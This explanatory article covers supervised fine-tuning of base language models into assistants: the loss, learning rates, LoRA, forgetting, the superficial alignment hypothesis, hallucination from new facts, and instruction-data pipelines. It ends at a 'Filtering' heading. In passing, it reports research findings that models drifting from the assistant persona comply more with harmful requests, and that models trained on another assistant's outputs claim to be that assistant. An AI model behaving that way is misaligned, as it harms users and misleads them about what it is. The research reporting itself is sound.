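# Supervised fine-tuning of base language models into assistants: data, learning rate and forgetting

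## What fine-tuning does to a base model

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Its developers first train it on trillions of words from web pages, books and code. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the base model to act as an assistant. It uses instruction data, a collection of example conversations that each contain one or more requests and the responses the developers want. The model learns to predict those responses. SFT can also damage abilities the base model already had and safety behaviour from earlier rounds of training, so developers have to check for this damage as carefully as they check for improvements.

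In an example from OpenAI's early work, GPT-3, the company's base model of 2020, continued the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a six year old in a few sentences" with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old". Jurafsky and Martin (2025) reprint this output in *Speech and Language Processing* as a failure to follow instructions. It is a reasonable continuation, though, because the prompt could well come from a list of exercises on a web page, where the next line would be another exercise. InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned to follow instructions, began its reply to much the same request with "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw". Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) includes this reply, along with a comment from Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, who compared GPT-3's behaviour to guessing how a random web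 page would go on. InstructGPT had also gone through reinforcement learning, so its answer shows the combined effect of SFT and a later stage.

The base model often already contains the relevant fact. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) compares two models' responses to the unfinished sentence "The president of the United States in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base answered George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on that base model, named Bush in a full sentence, added the dates of his two terms and stopped.

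### The quantities in a training run

Language models work on tokens, chunks of text that may be a word, part of a word or a single character. A typical vocabulary has 50,000 to 200,000 tokens (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens to Agents*). At each position in a text, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them.

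It does so by way of a loss, a single number that is high when the model's predictions fit the training text badly and low when they fit it well. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the direction and the rate at which the loss changes when that weight moves a little. A gradient step then moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

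Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, compares gradient descent to finding the lowest point of a dark landscape with a ball by repeatedly letting it roll a little and stopping it. The learning rate sets how far the ball rolls each time. The loss is sure to fall only if the step is small enough. With a large learning rate, the loss can rise because the gradient doesn't account for the landscape's curvature. Common optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient before applying it, but the learning rate plays the same role.

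Each training step computes the gradient on a small random portion of the examples, called a batch, because using the whole dataset for every step would take too much computation. One pass through all the examples is called an epoch. With 13,000 examples and batches of 32, an epoch takes a little over 400 steps.

Developers also hold back some examples from training and compute the loss on them. If this validation loss rises while the training loss keeps falling, the model is overfitting, which means it is memorising the training examples rather than learning something general. Validation loss is an imperfect guide in SFT, however. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports that the validation loss showed overfitting after the first of 16 epochs, but human ratings of the answers improved with the extra epochs.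 A likely reason is that a good answer can be worded in many ways, and the validation loss measures only how well the model predicts the wording in the dataset.

### The SFT loss and a worked example

Call the prompt x and the tokens of the desired response y₁, y₂ and so on. The SFT loss for one example is

L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The SFT loss is the sum, over the response tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives each token, given the prompt and the response tokens before it. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, and the amount added rises steeply as the probability approaches zero. Training code usually averages over tokens instead of summing. Pretraining uses the same loss on ordinary text. Jurafsky and Martin explain that SFT is called "supervised" because each request comes with a response that someone has marked as the right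 one. The prompt tokens serve as context and usually do not count towards the loss, a rule called the loss mask.

Suppose the prompt is "Translate to French: The small dog" and the desired response is "Le petit chien". GPT-3 continued this prompt in English, with the dog crossing the road. Suppose also that each word of the response is a single token, and that the model gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8. These numbers are invented, but the low probability for "petit" is plausible because most French adjectives follow the noun, so a model might well expect "chien" straight after "Le". The losses are 0.69, 2.30 and 0.22, with a mean of 1.07.

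The network computes a raw score for each token before it produces probabilities. The gradient of the loss with respect to the right token's score is p − 1, where p is that token's probability. A gradient step therefore raises the score in proportion to 1 − p, which is 0.5 for "Le", 0.9 for "petit" and 0.2 for "chien". To calculate the effect of one step, we assume that a single rival token holds all the remaining probability at each position, and we apply a step of size 0.5 directly to the scores.

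| Token | Probability before | Loss before | Probability after | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| petit | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.21 | 1.54 |
| chien | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.19 |
| Mean | | 1.07 | | 0.73 |

All three probabilities rise, and the least expected token accounts for most of the fall in the loss. Real steps are far smaller, and their effect accumulates over hundreds or thousands of steps. Probabilities at a position sum to one, so raising one token's probability lowers the others. After "Le", the probability of "chien" drops from 0.9 to 0.79, and in a real vocabulary good alternatives become less likely along with bad ones. A real step also changes weights that the model uses for every text, including text unrelated to the example, rather than adjusting the scores at each position separately.

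### Changing every weight, or a small addition

In full fine-tuning, every weight of the model may change. That takes a lot of memory for a model with billions of weights, because the training program has to store gradients and other running quantities for each of them. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the common alternative. It freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W, the model then uses

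W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The developer picks a small rank r, often between 8 and 64, and α is a fixed constant that scales the addition to W. Training updates only A and B. B normally starts at zero, so W′ equals W when training begins.

A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million weights, while A and B at rank 16 hold 131,072 between them, less than 1% as many. But the product BA can change W along at most r independent directions, however long the training runs. Barolo also points out that because the additions are separate from the model, a developer can train several on different data and swap them in as needed.

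### How far the model moves, and what it can lose

The usual measure of how much training has changed a model's behaviour is the KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler), which compares two sets of probabilities. For a new model π and an old one π_ref, on a prompt x,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise. In the example above, the step changed the probabilities of "petit" and "chien" after "Le" from 0.10 and 0.90 to 0.21 and 0.79, a divergence of about 0.057. With the old and new models exchanged, the figure is about 0.046. The two directions differ, which is why Lambert cautions that the popular phrase "KL distance" is loose.

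The formula weights each output by how often the new model produces it, which points to the distinction between on-policy and off-policy data. On-policy data is sampled from the model being trained, while off-policy data comes from people or other models. SFT on human demonstrations is off-policy. At every position, the model receives the demonstrator's earlier tokens, even where it would have written something else, and the tokens it was least likely to choose have the largest losses. Reinforcement learning of the kind used for InstructGPT is on-policy because it samples responses from the current model.

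Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of earlier abilities caused by training on something new. McCloskey and Cohen (1989) demonstrated it in a small neural network. They trained the network on the 17 single-digit addition problems that involve a one until it answered all of them correctly, then trained it on the 17 that involve a two. After a single round on the new problems, it could no longer answer the old ones properly. At first it even got worse at 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets. In a companion experiment with lists of paired items, the network learned two lists without trouble when it trained on them together, and forgot the first only when it trained on one after the other.

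SFT is also sequential, with the new data coming after pretraining ends. A tiny network trained on 17 sums is a poor guide to how much a model with billions of weights will forget, but large models do lose some performance. During the reinforcement learning stage of InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues saw scores fall below GPT-3's on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing pretraining text into the updates removed much of the drop.

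### From collections of tasks to written demonstrations

Instruction tuning began with datasets that researchers already had. FLAN, a 2021 Google project, took 62 datasets for tasks such as translation and summarisation, with up to 30,000 examples from each, and rewrote them as instructions with responses. To find out whether a model could learn to follow instructions in general, the researchers left one type of task out of the training data and then tested the model on it, as Hanada recounts. Models with 68 billion and 137 billion weights improved on the missing task, but those with 8 billion or fewer got worse, perhaps because the training tasks used up their capacity.

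To train InstructGPT, OpenAI had about 40 contractors write responses to some 13,000 prompts, which came partly from users of an early InstructGPT model and partly from the contractors themselves. SFT of GPT-3 on these responses was the first of three steps. In the second, contractors ranked several model outputs for the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict their preferences. In the third, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the SFT model to produce outputs that the reward model scored higher. Raters ranked the resulting model first, followed by the SFT model, GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt, and plain GPT-3.

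The InstructGPT paper also compares the two kinds of data fairly directly. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN, and separately on about a million from T0, a similar collection. The FLAN version won 29.8% of comparisons against the SFT model, which was trained on 13,000 demonstrations, and the T0 version won 26.8%. Such collections focus on classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The test favoured the SFT model because the test prompts came from the same source as its training prompts, though from different customers. The result is good evidence that data should resemble the intended use, but it does not establish that the task collections were poor data for other purposes.

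### The place of SFT in a 2026 pipeline

InstructGPT's three steps have since grown into a longer sequence. Pretraining now often ends with mid-training, a shorter stage on a more selective mix of text. SFT follows, and then preference training, which teaches the model to favour the better of two responses. *Post-training* (2026), a set of course slides from SFUNatLangLab, lists the stages in this order and notes that developers may repeat them. Many developers finish with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that has to pass tests.

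SFT is a small part of total training. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that the whole InstructGPT procedure used less than 2% of the computing and data used for pretraining. The amount of instruction data varies between models. By Lambert's rough count, InstructGPT used about 10,000 examples, Tülu 3 about a million in 2024, and DeepSeek R1, a 2025 reasoning model, more than 100,000. Developers have increased computing at all stages, with a growing share going to reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. SFT still matters because later stages start from the model it produces, and many include a KL penalty for moving too far from that model.

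Many models that developers now release as "base" have already trained on chat-formatted text, partly because the web contains so many conversations with chatbots and partly because some developers add instruction data during mid-training. Such a model may answer a question sensibly before any SFT. Others still treat instructions as text to complete, as the base version of Ministral 3 3B, a small open model, did when Barolo ran it and the instruction-tuned version. Separating the effects of SFT from behaviour the model already had therefore requires running the base model on the same prompts first.

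## What a model learns from instruction examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, a common explanation for why SFT needs so little data compared with pretraining. It holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities during pretraining, and that alignment, the paper's term for training a model to be an assistant, teaches "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, a base model can already continue many kinds of text, including helpful answers, and SFT teaches it to produce that kind. If this is right, instruction data should be varied and have a consistent style, but it doesn't have to be large, and it is a poor way to teach new facts.

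### A thousand examples, or only a prompt

Zhou and colleagues made LIMA by fine-tuning LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 pairs of prompts and responses, about 750,000 tokens in total. They took 750 pairs from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves and took 50 from an existing collection of tasks. The prompts covered many subjects, but the responses kept to the style of a helpful assistant.

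Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other assistants on 300 test prompts. They preferred LIMA's answer, or saw no clear difference, in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4 and 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model that had also gone through reinforcement learning. Because these percentages include ties, they make LIMA look closer to GPT-4, its strongest rival, than it was. Workers preferred GPT-4's answer 57% of the time. LIMA did better than a copy of the same base model trained on 52,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset.

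Zhou and colleagues tested what made the examples effective by training a smaller LLaMA model on sets of 2,000 examples. Filtering Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the average helpfulness rating by about half a point on a six-point scale. Stack Exchange's varied questions also worked better than wikiHow's uniform how-to titles. These results are only indirect evidence for the hypothesis, because people who compare open-ended answers respond to style as well as substance.

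Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared base and fine-tuned models token by token. They had a fine-tuned model answer 1,000 prompts, then gave the base model the same prompt and the answer so far, and checked how it ranked the fine-tuned model's next token. On average, the base model ranked 77.7% of these tokens first. In the three pairs of models they examined, only 5–7% fell outside its top three. These were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank" at the start of an answer, "However" in the middle, and words of apology or refusal. The base model also ranked first most of the tokens that carried names, figures and other factual content.

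This count understates the change in behaviour, because a few changed tokens can decide the whole response. The base model is always given the fine-tuned model's earlier words, and once an answer has begun with "Thank you for asking!", any model is likely to continue helpfully. Lin and colleagues found that the two models differed most in the first few tokens, where a base model might instead start another exercise or repeat the question.

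Lin and colleagues also tried to get the same effect without any training. Their method, URIAL, puts a description of a helpful assistant and three sample exchanges before each request, 1,011 tokens in total. OpenAI models rated the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factuality and safety. With this prompt, the base model Mistral 7B averaged 4.63, against 4.44 for its fine-tuned version. The weaker Llama 2 7B averaged 4.33, slightly below its chat version's 4.47. With only a bare template, it had scored far lower, at 2.90. URIAL was weak on code and mathematics, and Lin and colleagues wrote that such tasks may still need fine-tuning.

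### The hypothesis as a number of bits

The dispute over the hypothesis has been hard to settle because "knowledge", "capabilities" and "formats" have no exact meaning in it. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced these words with a quantity. A task T consists of a set of inputs, the probability of each and a rule for scoring outputs. Its complexity at performance δ is the length of the shortest program with an average score of at least δ. If the program may also use a model with weights θ, the complexity becomes

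C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P, θ) ≥ δ }

where P ranges over all programs. The hypothesis then states that many useful tasks have a high complexity on their own and a low one given a pretrained model. A program that solves 90% of school mathematics problems from scratch would have to handle English, plan the steps and do the arithmetic. With a language model available, the program may need little more than a prompt.

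No procedure can find the shortest program in general, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit on the shortest length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built programs that contained compressed prompts, compressed training examples or the weights of a LoRA adapter, and counted everything in each program except standard Python libraries. LIMA's small dataset, URIAL's prompt and LoRA's small set of weights can therefore all be compared by program length. Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, training examples among those of medium length, and LoRA among the longest.

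They tested three open base models, SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B, on school mathematics (the GSM8K benchmark), translation from English to French, and instructions that a program can check (IFEval). Without adaptation, none of the models solved more than 29.6% of the mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. A 3,992-bit program raised Olmo 3 7B's translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. Instruction following needed larger programs, with the best scores at a little over 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, which is still tiny compared with the terabytes of text used in pretraining.

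Post-training, which includes SFT and the later stages, makes good performance easier to reach. The base version of Olmo 3 7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best mathematics score, while the finished assistant gained little from going beyond 10,000 bits. Post-training also raised the best scores the researchers reached with SmolLM3, from 58.4% to 82.8% on mathematics and from 49.6% to 70.5% on instructions. The developers of both models included training data for these two benchmarks in post-training, which may explain part of the gain. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of SFT from that of the later stages.

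### Evidence that training also adds ability

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that scores on tasks that need reasoning keep improving with more examples. If SFT only exposed what a model could already do, those scores should level off after a few examples. Raghavendra et al. also found that suitable post-training made models much better at using new knowledge in multi-step questions. They called the hypothesis an over-simplification at best.

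*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) defines superficial knowledge as whatever a base model can gain from changes to its final layer alone, which turns internal activity into token scores. Those changes were enough to make answers safe and non-toxic, but they did not close the gap on GSM8K or on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that there is no reason to limit "superficial" to one layer. In their tests, changing only that layer gave programs that were neither short nor accurate.

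Much of the disagreement depends on the choice of δ. With a program of about 150 kilobytes, Olmo 3 32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K, and even the longest programs barely improved on that, so a higher score may require far more information. The hypothesis works well for the step from an unusable base model to a good assistant, but it is less convincing for the step from good to excellent, where larger datasets continue to help. A change of a few hundred bytes can also have large effects on behaviour, so the choice of examples matters even if the change is "superficial".

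### One speaker out of many

Pretraining text comes from teachers, novelists, advertisers and people arguing on forums, and a base model can continue as any of them. A simple way to describe this is to treat its predictions as a mixture of speakers:

p(y | x) = Σₛ wₛ pₛ(y | x)

Here wₛ is the weight of speaker s after prompt x, and pₛ is the probability that this speaker would give response y. If the weights are computed from raw scores with a softmax, as token probabilities are, a gradient step on y changes each speaker's score in proportion to rₛ − wₛ, where rₛ is the share of y's total probability that comes from that speaker. The step therefore shifts weight toward the speakers who were likely to give the response.

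As an invented example, suppose the weights are 0.2 for a helpful expert, 0.5 for a list of exercises and 0.3 for a joker, and their probabilities of producing the desired response are 0.4, 0.01 and 0.1. The expert accounts for 70% of the response's total probability, so a step of size 1 on the speaker scores raises the expert's weight from 0.20 to 0.35. The next example may be about cooking instead of the moon, but it comes from the same kind of speaker, so it shifts the weights the same way. This would explain why LIMA's combination of varied prompts and uniform responses worked so well. A real network has no explicit list of speakers, but *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives much the same account, in which pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant.

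Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this character inside three finished assistants, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to play 275 roles, such as consultant and ghost, and asked it the same 240 questions in each role. For each role, they averaged the model's activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text, into one vector. In all three models, the direction along which these vectors varied most ran from fantastical characters to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The default assistant lay close to the professional end, 0.03 away on a scale where the two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1. On the nine directions with the next most variation, it lay nearer the middle.

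Much of this structure exists before SFT. When the base version of Gemma processed the same responses, the main directions were nearly identical. Lu and colleagues also added the direction from the fine-tuned models to the activations of two base models as they completed phrases such as "My job is to". The base models then described themselves more often as therapists or consultants and less often in religious terms. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar result for directions that represent character traits: vectors taken from early in pretraining still changed the behaviour of the finished model. It also found that post-training suppressed traits mostly during preference training. SFT may therefore account for only part of the assistant's character, and Lu and colleagues' finished models had also been through later training stages.

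The resulting character can shift during a conversation. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, Lu and colleagues found that models stayed close to the assistant character when helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it when the user was in emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature. The content of the latest user message explained 53–77% of the variation in how close a model was to that character. Models that had drifted away were also more likely to comply with a harmful request on the next turn, though the correlation was moderate (0.39–0.52).

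The assistant direction also differs between languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, extracted it from Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. Its cosine similarity to the English direction ranged from 0.378 to 0.911, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. In languages with fewer resources, the model's default state was farther from the helpful end. Developers who want the same assistant in every language therefore can't rely on tests in English.

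### Facts the base model does not know

Human experts and stronger models often write responses that contain facts the base model never learned, and SFT trains the model to state them anyway. Researchers had long suspected that this teaches models to hallucinate, or state falsehoods fluently. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using short factual questions and PaLM 2-S, a Google base model. They asked the base model each question ten times, each time after a different set of example questions, and collected its top answer and 16 randomly sampled answers. They classed a fact as unknown if none of these answers was correct.

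They then kept the size of the training set constant and varied the share of unknown facts. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on held-back questions peaked, after 5–10 epochs, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. After 50 epochs it had learned them all, and accuracy on other questions had dropped. The relation was close to a straight line:

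accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts the model has learned, and U is the share made up of unknown facts it has learned. For a dataset that is half known and half unknown, the formula gives about 41% when the model has learned only the known half, and about 36% when it has learned everything. Training on facts the model got right only some of the time worked better than restricting training to the facts it knew best, with 43.6% accuracy against 40.5%.

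Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). When they trained the smallest Qwen model on equal numbers of known and unknown facts, its accuracy on well-known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points. When they trained it on known facts alone, its accuracy stayed near 96%. The model learned about 95% of the unknown facts, so SFT can teach new facts, but it made the model less accurate on facts it already knew. Ordinary instruction data had a smaller effect. After training on 15,000 Alpaca examples, accuracy on held-out facts fell from the base model's 82.0% to 79.5%.

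The damage could come from running out of storage, from a learned habit of answering even when the model doesn't know, or from new facts interfering with similar old ones. Kaplan and colleagues trained models on invented facts to tell these explanations apart. Forgetting grew sharply with the number of new facts when they concerned made-up names that resembled real ones, but there was almost none when they concerned random strings of characters, even with a million new facts. This is strong evidence for interference, at least in models that give short answers.

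The effect of new facts also depends on where they are concentrated. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model on fictional biographies with four kinds of fact, such as university and year of birth. When every example of one kind was new, accuracy on known facts of that kind fell by more than half, and accuracy on other kinds fell too. Even a few new facts did considerable harm if the training data contained no known facts of the same kind. A small batch of examples on an unfamiliar subject can therefore be riskier than its share of the dataset suggests.

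For longer answers, a habit of guessing also seems to play a part. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split the responses in 3,468 real conversations into separate claims and questioned the base version of Qwen 3 4B about each. The model could consistently recall 79.4% of the claims that required knowledge. They then trained it on versions of the data that had the same prompts and 302 refusals but different shares of known claims, and asked each resulting model for 500 short biographies.

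| Known claims in the training responses | Biographies refused | Supported claims among those made |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

All three versions saw the same number of refusals in training, but only the one trained entirely on known claims refused often. A plausible reason is that a model can learn to refuse when it lacks knowledge only if the answers it trains on stay within what it knows. However, the version trained entirely on known claims also made the fewest supported claims, 2,679 compared with 4,268 for the 50% version. Accuracy did not rise steadily with the share of known claims, since the 50% and 0% versions were about equally accurate.

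### Examples the model fails to learn

A model can also finish SFT without learning some of its training examples. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, trained Qwen, LLaMA and OLMo 2 models until the loss levelled off, then tested them on the same data. They turned each example into a multiple-choice question with the original response as the correct option, and ran it five times. An example counted as unlearned if the model chose correctly in less than 20% of the runs, meaning in none of the five. Across ten datasets, an average of 15.3% of examples (±2.1 points) were unlearned.

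The figure depends on the test. A model guessing independently among four options would fail all five runs about 24% of the time, so some failures could be due to chance, although the researchers found that the same examples failed across repeated tests. But recognising a correct response is easier than writing one, so the test may miss examples the model could not reproduce. To find out why examples failed, Xue and colleagues identified five likely causes and tried a remedy for each.

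| Cause | Remedy | Gain in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|
| The base model lacks knowledge the example relies on | More pretraining on relevant documents, then SFT again | 9.4–14.1 |
| The base model is confident of a different answer | More pretraining on documents about the disputed point | 1.6–2.8 |
| Similar examples contradict each other | Remove wrong ones and keep other conflicts in separate batches | 2.5–2.9 |
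| Later data overwrites earlier data | Shuffle, and repeat data on which scores have dropped | 1.2–1.5 |
| Training ends before the model learns rare or complex patterns | Add epochs until validation loss rises | 1.8–1.9 |

The gains come from different tests, so they do not rank the causes exactly. They are also changes in average accuracy, which can rise even if the model has not learned a particular group of examples. Missing knowledge still stands out because extra epochs of SFT helped only slightly when the model lacked the relevant knowledge.

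Learning every example can be the wrong goal when some examples contain facts new to the model. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, the best point to stop training came while most unknown facts were still unlearned, and training until the model had learned them lowered its accuracy on other factual questions. Before adding epochs to fix an unlearned example, a developer should check whether the base model can produce the answer under any prompt. If it can't, training on more documents about the subject before SFT is a better remedy than more passes over the example.

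## Assembling the instruction data

To assemble instruction data, developers collect prompts, obtain a response to each one, filter the results, remove questions that also appear in their tests, and set the share of each kind of data. Two recent open projects document these steps in detail. The larger is Jais 3, a family of six Arabic-centred models with 0.9 to 375 billion weights, which the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released with two companies. The technical report, *Jais 3* (2026), describes an SFT mixture of 40.8 billion tokens in 22.2 million examples. These come from 138 entries, each a dataset or part of one with its own sampling weight, and the team drew them from a pool more than four times as large.

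The other project is Dolci Instruct, a collection of 2.15 million prompts with responses. The Allen Institute for AI used it to train the two Olmo 3 Instruct models, which have 7 and 32 billion weights (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). Both projects start SFT from a model that had already been fine-tuned, not from a base model. Jais 3 adapts K2 Horizon, an assistant that had finished post-training, and Olmo 3 Instruct starts from the SFT version of a reasoning model. Their data therefore shows how developers extend an assistant as well as how they make one.

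### Collecting prompts

Prompts from real users show what people ask for. Dolci Instruct includes 302,406 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. InstructGPT's advantage over models trained on FLAN is further evidence for using prompts that resemble the intended use. But users repeat themselves, and their requests rarely require some of the skills a developer wants to teach. Ettinger and colleagues later capped WildChat at 35% of the mix when they chose prompts for preference training.

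Generated prompts can fill the gaps. For questions about the 22 member states of the Arab League, the Jais team divided the subject into 29 categories with subtopics. It then had a language model write questions for each country and subtopic, varying the difficulty, the form and the person asking (such as a student or a traveller). About 70% of the examples are in the country's dialect and the rest in Modern Standard Arabic. The process produced 1.37 million examples for the final mixture, far more than native speakers could have written.

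Generated prompts are often easier than real ones and can give the answer away. *Jais 3* documents the second problem in multiple-choice questions that the team generated for a short training stage before SFT. The correct option was the longest in 38–57% of the questions, compared with about 25% by chance, so a model could learn to pick the longest option, which would not help on tests without that pattern. When the team generated questions about long documents for SFT, it rejected those that a model could answer from surface cues such as option length.

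Known failures are a third source of training examples. Native speakers who tested an earlier Jais model found that it usually understood misspelled questions unless the misspelling was itself a word. For example, when a one-letter error changed "fasting" to "the hunter" in a question about the benefits of fasting, the model described the benefits of hunting. The speakers wrote 1,392 prompts with misspellings, false premises or moral dilemmas, and a language model produced five variants of each. After filtering, 5,131 examples went into the mixture. The team also built 20,000 examples in which a misspelling had several plausible corrections, but left them out because the final model no longer had that weakness.

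*Motif 3* (2026), a report from Motif Technologies on a model with 314 billion weights, describes a more systematic version. The developers trained a preliminary SFT model and looked for the decisions that led to failure when it used tools. They generated similar situations with corrected actions, added them to the data, and restarted SFT from the pretrained model, so the preliminary model affects the final one only through the data. This approach targets faults the model actually has, but it can find them only in tasks the developers thought to try.

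### Obtaining responses

Human experts can supply knowledge and judgement that no available model has, but they are slow and expensive. Contractors wrote 13,000 examples for InstructGPT, while the Jais mixture has more than a thousand times as many. Developers now therefore take most responses from strong language models and use people to write difficult prompts and check samples. Prompts stay useful longer than responses. For Dolci Instruct, Ettinger and colleagues kept prompts from older datasets but replaced the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers with new ones from GPT-4.1.

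A model that writes training responses also passes on its mistakes. The Jais team checked a set of synthetic questions and answers from the stage before SFT and estimated that 18.6% of the answers were wrong. The rate was about 10% for high-school humanities and about 75% for researcher-level abstract algebra and physics. After repairing 22,577 answers and dropping 23,667, the team estimated that at least 9% of the remaining answers were wrong. The teacher model is thus least reliable on advanced material, where developers most need its help. Gekhman and colleagues found that even correct answers can increase hallucination if they rest on facts the student model lacks.

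Models trained on another assistant's answers may also claim to be that assistant. In 13.7 million conversations from K2 Horizon's earlier training, the Jais team found 27,120 in which the assistant identified itself as another model, usually ChatGPT. In 84% of these cases, the name appeared in the reasoning trace, the working that a model writes before its answer. A standard identity filter missed 41% of the cases, because most of them were in reasoning traces, which it doesn't check. A developer who checks only final answers may discover the problem only when users ask the finished model who made it.

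Translation is a cheap way to get instruction data in languages that have little of it. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) used it in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* for Gnani.AI's model, which covers English and eight Indian languages. They translated the prose that users see but left code, mathematics and the names of software functions unchanged, since a tool call with a translated function name would fail. They set incomplete translations aside because filling the gaps with English could have taught the model to switch languages halfway through an answer.

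Examples of tool use can involve real or simulated tools. Dolci Instruct includes about 29,000 records of a model using real scientific databases and web search, and 200,000 in which a language model invented the user, the tool's replies and the assistant's actions. The real records cover only 11 functions, while the simulated ones cover 42,600. But 76.1% of the web-search records involve several tool calls for one request, compared with 23.8% of the simulated ones. Real tools also produce genuine errors for the model to recover from. Ettinger and colleagues used both kinds because a model trained only on a few real tools may fail with an unfamiliar one.

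### A pipeline for long conversations

In conversations, assistants often stop following an early instruction, forget a fact the user gave, or abandon a correct answer when the user objects. The Jais team built a set of English and Arabic conversations to train models to avoid these failures. They used two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B and Google's Gemma 4 31B, both to write the conversations and to judge them.

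One model plans a scenario in which the last request depends on something from an earlier turn. This anchor may be an instruction, a fact about the user, a version of a document or a commitment by the assistant. A simulated user and a responder then act out the scenario over 8 to 20 messages. The responder sees the conversation but not the plan, so it has to find the dependency as a real assistant would.

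An audit then checks that the anchor is present and clear, that at least one exchange separates it from the last request, and that the last request doesn't repeat it. The strict form of the audit also checks that a different anchor would change the correct answer. The pipeline repairs conversations that narrowly fail. Sound conversations that lack the dependency can be included as general data after both judges have checked every assistant turn.

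To test the final answer further, a model writes it again from the visible conversation without seeing the original, and both judges must approve the new version. This step is needed because a judge that reads a plausible answer may accept it too easily. A model then answers every assistant turn again with explicit reasoning, and each new answer must agree with the original because later turns build on it. If an answer fails this check, the pipeline keeps the original answer without reasoning in a conversation with an anchor, but discards a general conversation. The process produced 8,063 conversations with an anchor and 4,192 general ones, which together supply 0.19% of the tokens in the mixture.

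The value of using two judges depends on how often they make the same mistakes. If each judge approves 10% of bad answers and rejects 10% of good ones, and their errors are independent, requiring both to approve lets through only 1% of bad answers but loses 19% of good ones. Judges that share training data or tendencies will both approve more bad answers than this, so the team chose judges from different model families. Losing some good examples is reasonable for a small set in which each error could teach the model something wrong about a whole conversation.

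For the much larger set of questions about Arab countries, the team used the opposite rule and rejected an answer only when both judge models found it factually wrong. With the same invented error rates, this would keep 99% of good answers but also 19% of bad ones. Agreement between models is a useful check on reasoning and style, but facts need to be checked against a source outside the models. The team knew that both judges and the writer could share a false belief or miss a recent change, so it checked 220,511 examples, from the topics with the most errors, against a fixed copy of Arabic Wikipedia. When the retrieved passages didn't support an answer, one model rewrote it from those passages and another audited it again.

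### Filtering

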